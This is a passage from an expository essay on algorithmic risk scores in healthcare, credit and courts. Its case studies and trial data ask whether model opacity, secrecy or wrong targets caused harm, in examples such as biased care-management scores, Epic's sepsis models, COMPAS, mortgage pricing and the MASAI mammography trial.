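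At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score. To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

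The cause was that the model predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their health. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poor transport, difficulty taking time off work, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

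The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. They examined the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic conditions they had | Share of them who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
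| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model worse at finding expensive patients. Whether cost was the wrong target therefore depends partly on whether the programme is meant to save money. Health systems, however, presented the programme as a way to help people with complex needs.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

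The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried training the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process and did not need to simplify the model.

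### A secret formula for predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a type of weighted formula that experts can usually read, but Epic kept it proprietary. The company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

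In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 63%, so it ranked a patient with sepsis below one without it in more than a third of pairs.

With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of those stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of these cases. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

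Epic's own tests had put the AUC between 76% and 83%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total sample of 922,754, and found an AUC of 65%. Results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside estimates ranging from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%.

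Part of the gap comes from how researchers define sepsis. One of the 2021 study's researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after they had noticed the problem it was supposed to predict.

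### A more complex sepsis model

Epic's second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, was a black-box model made of many decision trees, and hospitals could adjust it using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold separately at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

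| | First version (regression) | Second version (decision trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of patients with alerts who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The black-box version did better on every measure at all four health systems. This is a rare comparison of a simple and a complex model, both secret, on the same patients and task. But Epic had also addressed known problems with the first version, and all four health systems had adjusted the second to their own patients, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the added complexity.

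The new version still produced many false alarms. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

These results may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. The AUCs above also count each hospital stay as one case, although the model may score a patient hundreds of times. When the researchers assessed every prediction separately over the whole stay, the AUC fell to between 72% and 83%.

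### COMPAS and conflicting measures of fairness

The best-known dispute about a court score began in 2016, when ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with defendants' later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it found that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that a score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness.

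Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, police rearrest 60% of those rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk, so the score is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested after a high rating | 300 | 120 |
| Rearrested after a low rating | 100 | 160 |
| Share of people not rearrested who had a high rating | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
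| Share of people rearrested who had a low rating | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

Among people who aren't rearrested, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to have received a high rating. This gap arises because the overall rearrest rate is 40% in group A and 28% in group B. Two teams of researchers have proved that a score can't satisfy both standards unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rearrest rate. Their result applies to published points scores as well as neural networks, so disclosing the COMPAS formula wouldn't have settled the argument.

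In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. This agrees with Rudin's finding that three short rules could match COMPAS, and it suggests that the tool's many extra inputs added little accuracy.

The extra inputs in COMPAS may do harm, since Rudin says typing errors seem to be common in it and have sometimes determined bail decisions. Two people with identical histories could therefore receive different decisions because of a typing error. An audit that compares groups will tend to miss these errors, because they may be spread across both groups and reduce overall accuracy only slightly. Finding them requires checking each person's form against their record.

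In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argue that the debate about group fairness has distracted people from secrecy, which lets errors of this kind go unnoticed. A defendant who finds a mistake on the form can't work out how much it changed the score without knowing the formula. Disclosing the formula would help that defendant, but couldn't resolve the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

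### Why the faults took so long to find

The four scores failed for different reasons, and none of these failures depended on the model being too complex to understand.

| Score | Main fault | Did technical opacity cause it? | Did secrecy delay its discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR | Wrong coefficient near the transplant threshold | No, the equation was short | No, the equation was public |
| Care-management score | Wrong target | No, any accurate model of cost would share the fault | Probably, by limiting access to data |
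| First Epic sepsis model | Poor transfer to new hospitals, and a questionable input | No, it was a regression | Probably, but hospitals could have tested it |
| COMPAS | Wrongly entered inputs | No, its opacity came from secrecy | Yes for individual errors, but not for the gap between groups |

The kidney equation was the easiest to read, but its fault may have lasted the longest. The MDRD equation came from a 1999 study, 23 years before OPTN required race-neutral calculations. Doctors could see the race adjustment throughout. Before 2021, laboratory reports typically listed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *Rewriting race based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access*. Because research supported the coefficient, seeing it gave doctors no particular reason to think it was wrong. To judge it, they needed evidence about its accuracy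 near the threshold and its effect on access to transplants.

Secrecy was more of an obstacle with the care-management score. Obermeyer and colleagues say that outsiders can often document a disparity in a proprietary system but can't establish its cause. They could identify the cause here because they had the model's inputs, outputs and target, along with patients' health records. The target was already public because a 2016 Society of Actuaries report had evaluated ten leading tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Anyone who read the report could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but measuring the resulting bias required data that few outsiders had.

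Hospitals using Epic's first model had both its scores and their patients' diagnoses, so they could have audited it without seeing the formula. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the system in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many alerts, more than a year before the audit appeared. If Epic had published the formula, outside experts might have questioned its use of antibiotic orders sooner.

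These cases don't refute Rudin's claim that faults last longer in black-box models. Testing that claim would require several black-box models with known faults, and only Epic's second version is clearly a black box here. Researchers also tend to audit scores that they already suspect or can get data for, so four failures are weak evidence of how often scores fail. An audit also can't show whether people would have fared better without a score, so researchers have run randomised trials of mammography AI and of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score.

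A faulty model may stay in use even after a clear audit. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better version, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model.

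## Loan data on simple scorecards and machine learning

Researchers can use loan records to score the same past borrowers with a simple formula and a complex model, then check each against who repaid. The main weakness of these records is that they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A model trained on accepted borrowers may misjudge people who are unlike them, and testing it on accepted borrowers won't reveal those errors. Some researchers partly address this by checking whether rejected applicants kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

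### How a scorecard differs from a learned model

A credit scorecard adds up points for facts in an applicant's record. Suppose everyone starts with 500 points. Applicants get 60 more if they have missed no payments in two years, or 20 if they have missed one. They get 50 for using less than a third of their credit limit and 40 for having an account at least five years old. Someone with one missed payment, low balances and an old account scores 500 + 20 + 50 + 40 = 610.

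Lenders usually derive the points from a logistic regression, or logit, which estimates how much each fact changes the odds of repayment. They often scale the points so that adding a fixed number of them doubles the odds. For example, if adding 20 points doubles the odds, and 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults at a score of 600, then 60 repay for every one who defaults at 620.

This scorecard subtracts 40 points for a missed payment for every borrower. A random forest can give the same missed payment a lot of weight for someone with one new card and very little for someone with 15 years of repaid loans. It learns such combinations from the data, often among hundreds of variables, which makes it a black-box model.

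### Who gains from a more flexible model

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared a logit with a random forest on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, the switch also widened the differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

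A better model could have this effect in two ways. It might infer a borrower's race from other variables, even if the lender left race out. Or it might fit the true pattern of risk more closely. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change in interest rates to the closer fit.

An invented example shows how a closer fit can hurt one group. Suppose there are equal numbers of borrowers at each of five levels of debt, and the true default rate rises with debt, slowly at first and then steeply. The old model can fit only a straight line, while the new one can fit the curve.

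| Position on the scale | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True default rate, and the new model's prediction | 6% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Old model's prediction | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | +2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

The new model raises predicted risk at both ends and lowers it in the middle. If all the members of one group are at the ends, their average predicted risk rises from 12% to 14% and everyone else's falls from 12% to 10.7%, even though neither model uses group membership as an input.

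Borrowers at the ends would pay more under the new model because it estimates their risk correctly. This counts as harm only if one objects to unequal outcomes and not just to mistaken ones. Either way, opacity isn't the cause, since the curve in this example is almost as easy to read as the line.

### Thin credit files

More flexible models also barely help people whose records contain too little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, on mortgage applicants, including rejected ones. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

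To find out whether the fault was in the model or the data, the researchers trained their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants. They used a logit with 35 variables, and a random forest and XGBoost with 219 each. They then fitted a separate model for each group, and tried giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training. Neither change had much effect on the gap in accuracy with any of the model types.

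The contents of people's credit files explained about half of the gap. VantageScore's AUC was 72% for consumers with only one or two accounts, compared with 85% for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have just one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a severe default on record, which makes future defaults harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson suggest that the rest of the gap may come from lenders who don't report missed payments and from differences in how predictable people's finances are.

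A noisy score hurts good borrowers because a sensible lender gives it less weight. If true creditworthiness and the noise both follow normal distributions, the lender's best estimate is

*estimate = group average + w × (score − group average)*

where *w* is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Suppose it is half as large as the spread in true creditworthiness for the majority, and therefore 1.1 times as large for the minority. Then *w* is 0.80 for the majority and 0.45 for the minority. If two applicants both score 50 points above the same average, the lender will treat the majority applicant as 40 points above it and the minority applicant as only 23 points above it.

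Blattner and Nelson calculate that making scores equally precise for both groups would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would correct rejections that were inefficient when lenders made them. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because people who can't borrow don't build the records that would help them borrow later. As in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's college example, the difficulty is missing information, which neither a simpler nor a more complex model can supply.

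### Mortgage prices with and without a loan officer

Lenders can also charge people more for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Latinx and Black borrowers in the United States paid significantly more interest than other borrowers who posed the same risk. They put the total cost at over $450 million a year.

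Researchers who study discrimination in lending often struggle to show that the borrowers they compare posed the same risk. Bartlett and colleagues avoided this problem by studying mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. These companies take over the risk of default for a fee, which they set with a grid based only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Insuring two borrowers in the same cell of the grid costs the lender the same, so any difference in their interest rates must come from something other than default risk.

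Bartlett and colleagues found in a 2019 draft that minority borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home, or $237 a year on a $300,000 loan, and 0.036 points more on refinancing. With online lenders that relied on algorithms, the gaps were 0.053 and 0.020 points. The researchers concluded that algorithms discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders.

The published version is less favourable to algorithms. It found similar gaps at online lenders and other lenders on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Online lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The draft had also found that face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than similar white applicants, while online lenders showed no such difference. The researchers called this result preliminary because they lacked some of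 the variables lenders use to approve loans.

These results compare software with people, but they can't show the effect of complexity because an online lender may price loans with either a neural network or a short table. Bartlett and colleagues suspect that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, or in places with little competition. A loan officer could do this by instinct, and software could do it with one readable line that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the rate in certain neighbourhoods. The researchers found the gap by comparing prices with the public grid, without needing to see any lender's formula.

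### The 620 cutoff

A well-known credit rule can also fail. The FICO score, which lenders have used more than any other since the mid-1990s, ranks people by their chance of a negative credit event, such as a missed payment, in the next two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cautioned lenders in their guidelines about borrowers with scores below 620, and that cutoff became a rule of thumb across the mortgage industry.

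Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, argue that the 620 cutoff made lenders careless. Before the financial crisis, lenders sold most subprime mortgages to investors in large bundles, a practice called securitisation. Investors could see a borrower's score but not whether the borrower's job was secure. If investors preferred loans at 620 or above, a lender could sell those loans easily and had less reason to check anything investors couldn't see.

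The researchers examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans that required little paperwork, lenders securitised more than twice as many just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above the line defaulted more often within two years, by 10–25% of the average default rate of 5%, even though those borrowers should have been very slightly safer. Loans with full paperwork had a similar cutoff at 600, but the researchers found no significant difference in defaults there. This fits their explanation, because full paperwork left less for a careless lender to miss.

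Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer a different explanation, that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to examine applicants with scores below 620 more carefully, and lenders did so whether or not they planned to sell the loan. The extra checks would reduce both loans and defaults below 620, even if securitisation had no effect. The jump in defaults would then be a sign that lenders were following the guideline.

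The share of loans that lenders sold can help test the two explanations against each other. If easier sales caused the carelessness, this share should also jump at 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't measure it with their main dataset, which contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans that lenders kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and in defaults at both 620 and 660, but no jump in the share sold.

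Keys and colleagues objected that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and another for loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman replied that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets weren't separate. They also found a jump in defaults, without a jump in sales, among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. A later study by Keys, Seru and Vig, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), used data on both sold and bank-held loans and again concluded that securitisation had affected the screening of low-paperwork subprime borrowers, partly through how quickly lenders could sell a loan.

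The missing jump in sales is a serious problem for the original argument, and it weakens the 620 cutoff as evidence that a legible rule caused harm. Both sides still agree that lenders checked applicants less carefully just above this well-known cutoff.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) gives better evidence that lenders adapted to what investors could see, and this evidence doesn't depend on a cutoff. The paper covers subprime mortgages securitised between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders had more reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when other facts suggested that the borrower was a poor risk. An earlier draft describes how interest rates depended increasingly on the reported information. A default model fitted to loans from a period with little securitisation then predicted defaults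 poorly for later loans.

To see why, imagine 100 applicants with the same score. Eighty have steady jobs and a 3% chance of default, and 20 have insecure jobs and a 15% chance. A lender who checks job security will refuse the 20, so the loans will default at a rate of 3%, and a model trained on them will predict 3% for this score. If the lender stops checking and accepts everyone, the default rate will rise to 5.4%. The model will still predict 3%, which is now too low, even though nobody has changed the score or the formula.

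A neural network trained on the same reported facts would have made the same mistake. The example also shows a limit of judging a model by its track record, since this model's good record came from years when lenders were still checking things that the data didn't show. Someone reading the formula would have seen that it left out job security, but would have needed to know how lenders were behaving to realise that the omission had begun to matter.

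### Restricting models or auditing them

A regulator who distrusts a lender's complex model could require a simple one instead. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out when this is a mistake. In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, and a regulator also wants something else, such as smaller gaps between groups. The regulator can understand only a summary of the lender's model based on a few variables. The regulator can either limit the lender to a model that simple, or allow a complex model and set conditions on the summary.

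Allowing the complex model is better for the regulator whenever

*error in summarising the disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model*

The disagreement here is the difference between the model the lender would choose and the one the regulator would choose. Suppose the lender and regulator differ only on how heavily past missed payments should count. One variable is enough to describe that difference, whereas predicting default well may take hundreds. The regulator should then check only how the model treats missed payments. A simple model is the better choice when the disagreement is large and too complicated to summarise.

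The researchers tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their simulated lender used a black-box model (boosted trees) with 518 variables and approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. Without restrictions, its approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for majority applicants than for minority applicants. Limiting the lender to a five-variable formula narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

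The simulated regulator then allowed the complex model but audited it. It fitted a simple regression to the lender's scores, using five variables, and required the coefficients to match values it had chosen. The lender could comply by adjusting its scores:

*new score = old score − five-variable summary of old score + regulator's preferred summary*

This keeps everything in the complex model that the five variables don't capture. When the regulator picked the five variables that best predicted repayment, the gap in approvals fell to 0.9 points. When it picked the five most closely related to minority status, the gap fell to about zero, and the model still predicted repayment well. Auditing thus worked best when the regulator looked for a particular problem, although the variables chosen that way described the model less well overall.

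Rudin would ban black-box models only where an interpretable one performs equally well, so her proposal would not rule out the lender's model here. But the simulation's assumptions favored auditors. The lender complied exactly, and the regulator knew what to look for and had estimates of each borrower's race or ethnicity based on name and address. The regulator also wanted to reduce any gap in predicted repayment between groups, even gaps that reflected real differences in default. An audit designed to reduce such gaps could easily miss a fault that affected a few people in every group.

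### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers told similar stories, and many people blamed a sexist algorithm. New York's financial regulator then conducted an audit.

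The New York State Department of Financial Services interviewed people who had complained and examined the bank's records, including underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women. Women and men with similar credit records generally received similar results. Many of the couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person's own credit history. Someone who had only used a card on a spouse's account could have a much weaker history than the spouse.

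The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Customers suspected discrimination partly because nobody could tell them why their limits differed. An explanation might have prevented much of the suspicion, but the department was able to judge whether it was correct by comparing outcomes. Because the comparison held credit records constant, it couldn't show whether those records were a fair guide to women's ability to repay.

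### The duty to give reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The regulation that implements the Act generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders couldn't avoid the duty to give reasons by using a model too complex to explain. That duty is in the Act, so it doesn't depend on the bureau's guidance.

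A scorecard makes the duty easy to meet. If the borrower who scored 610 in the earlier example needed 640, the lender can see that the missed payment lowered the score by 40 points and that nothing else lowered it. A boosted-tree model has no fixed points to look up, so the lender has to estimate how much each variable contributed, and different estimation methods can produce different reasons. The applicant usually can't check whether the reason given is accurate.

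A statement of reasons can help someone correct a mistake in their file or learn what to improve. It doesn't show how the lender treated other people, so a woman who suspected discrimination in Apple Card decisions could not have used it to check. Talbert notes in The Regulatory Review (2026) that new state laws prioritize explanations for individuals. He would also require companies to report significant differences between groups to regulators, and let approved researchers study detailed system data in secure facilities, as the US Census Bureau already does with its own records.

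## Randomised trials in screening and pretrial release

Audits and loan records can't show how people would have fared without a score. Comparing hospitals that bought a system with hospitals that didn't can't reliably show this either, because the buyers may have had better doctors or healthier patients. A randomised trial assigns people at random to have their cases handled with or without the system. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in every other respect, including things nobody recorded, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance alone might produce.

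Researchers have run randomised trials of a neural network that helps radiologists read mammograms, and of a published points score for bail decisions, simple enough for a defendant to calculate by hand. If opacity were the main source of danger, one would expect the points score to do better than the neural network.

### A neural network in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a workflow in which software decides whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network. These networks are designed for images and, like other neural networks, are black-box models.

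Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so the software never cleared a woman on its own.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Swedish clinics invite most women every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, but others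 were already visible and radiologists missed them, so a workflow that missed more cancers would lead to more interval cancers.

The main results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

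| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who had a correct negative result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Each woman's examination is normally read twice, so this means about 88% of examinations had only one reader.

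### Whether AI reduced interval cancers

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, or about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women at the standard group's rate. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard group's rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI workflow met the non-inferiority criterion.

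The 12% fall doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The two rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The trial would have needed more than five times as many women for the same fall to be statistically significant.

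The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large or locally advanced ones (38 versus 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity can improve because screening finds more cancers, even if it prevents no interval cancers:

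*sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)*

If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and still had the standard group's 1.76 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 6.4 / 8.16, or 78%. So most of the improvement could have come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The European panel thinks this unlikely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. These findings are reasonable evidence of a real benefit, though some slow-growing cancers that would never cause symptoms are also small and invasive.

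### How far the mammography result extends

MASAI tested one software system in one country's screening programme, and radiologists read every mammogram. It therefore can't show what would happen if software cleared women on its own. The researchers collected no data on ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the system worked equally well across ethnic groups.

MASAI also tested only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. In the comparison of versions, 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, a single reader would have examined about 13% of those cancers with the older version and about 6.5% with the newer one. The two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers (45.0% and 44.5%). The update looks like an improvement, but a hospital that installs it is using a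 model that the trial didn't test. Comparing two neural networks requires running both on the same images, because they can't be compared line by line like two versions of a points score.

Another reason to keep testing is that a system's threshold may not suit new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but was slightly worse at clearing healthy women. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care, so no patient was at risk. By monitoring its output, they discovered that the new data differed from the old and that the threshold needed resetting. With the original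 threshold, the system could have flagged too many women or too few.

Breast screening is also among the most favourable cases for opaque medical AI, so other uses may do worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags findings in images or during a procedure. In both, a doctor can check the flagged spot directly, which may make overreliance less likely than with a risk score alone. Even in MASAI, the benefit took time to become clear. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

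### A published points score for bail decisions

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether someone awaiting trial will miss a court date or face a new arrest. Its developers built it from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 US jurisdictions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, an organisation that helps courts use the score.

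The PSA uses nine factors, and its point system is public. Race and sex are not among the factors. Most of the points are as follows:

| Fact about the defendant | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 | 3 |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 if once, 4 if more | 1 if once, 2 if more |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – |
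| Any earlier conviction | 1 | – |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1 if one or two, 2 if more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 |

A published chart converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. Consider a 22-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. The total for missing court is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which converts to a score of 4. The total for a new arrest is 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7, which converts to a score of 5. A separate calculation, which also counts whether the current charge is violent, produces a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

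The PSA provides only scores. Each jurisdiction writes its own table that combines the scores with local law and policy to produce a recommendation, which judges are free to ignore.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA and its local recommendation from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a person's first hearing there, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to require cash bail or a "signature bond", which is a promise to return that costs nothing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial randomised cases. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and if the last digit was even, staff gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. In all cases, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest,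 and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people without the printout (74.8%) and 705 of 948 with it (74.4%). But they didn't entirely ignore the recommendations, as counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show:

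| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail despite a recommended signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Signature bond despite recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

The printout changed who got signature bonds without changing how many people got them. Commissioners who had the printout still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same trial, also found that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners had the printout. A shared score may therefore have made decisions more consistent, which has some value in itself if the score is good.

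### Whether the score reduced mistakes

Court records don't show how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to get round this. The share of people who needed cash bail set against them unnecessarily can be written as

*unnecessary cash bail = A − B*

where A is the share of people who would avoid a new arrest if they got a signature bond, and B is the share who got one and did avoid a new arrest. Nobody can observe A, but chance makes it about the same in both groups. It therefore cancels out when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's, leaving only B, which court records show.

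In Imai and colleagues' data, B was 494 of 943 people without the printout (52.4%) and 503 of 948 with it (53.1%). The printout therefore cut unnecessary cash bail by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in the commissioners' accuracy.

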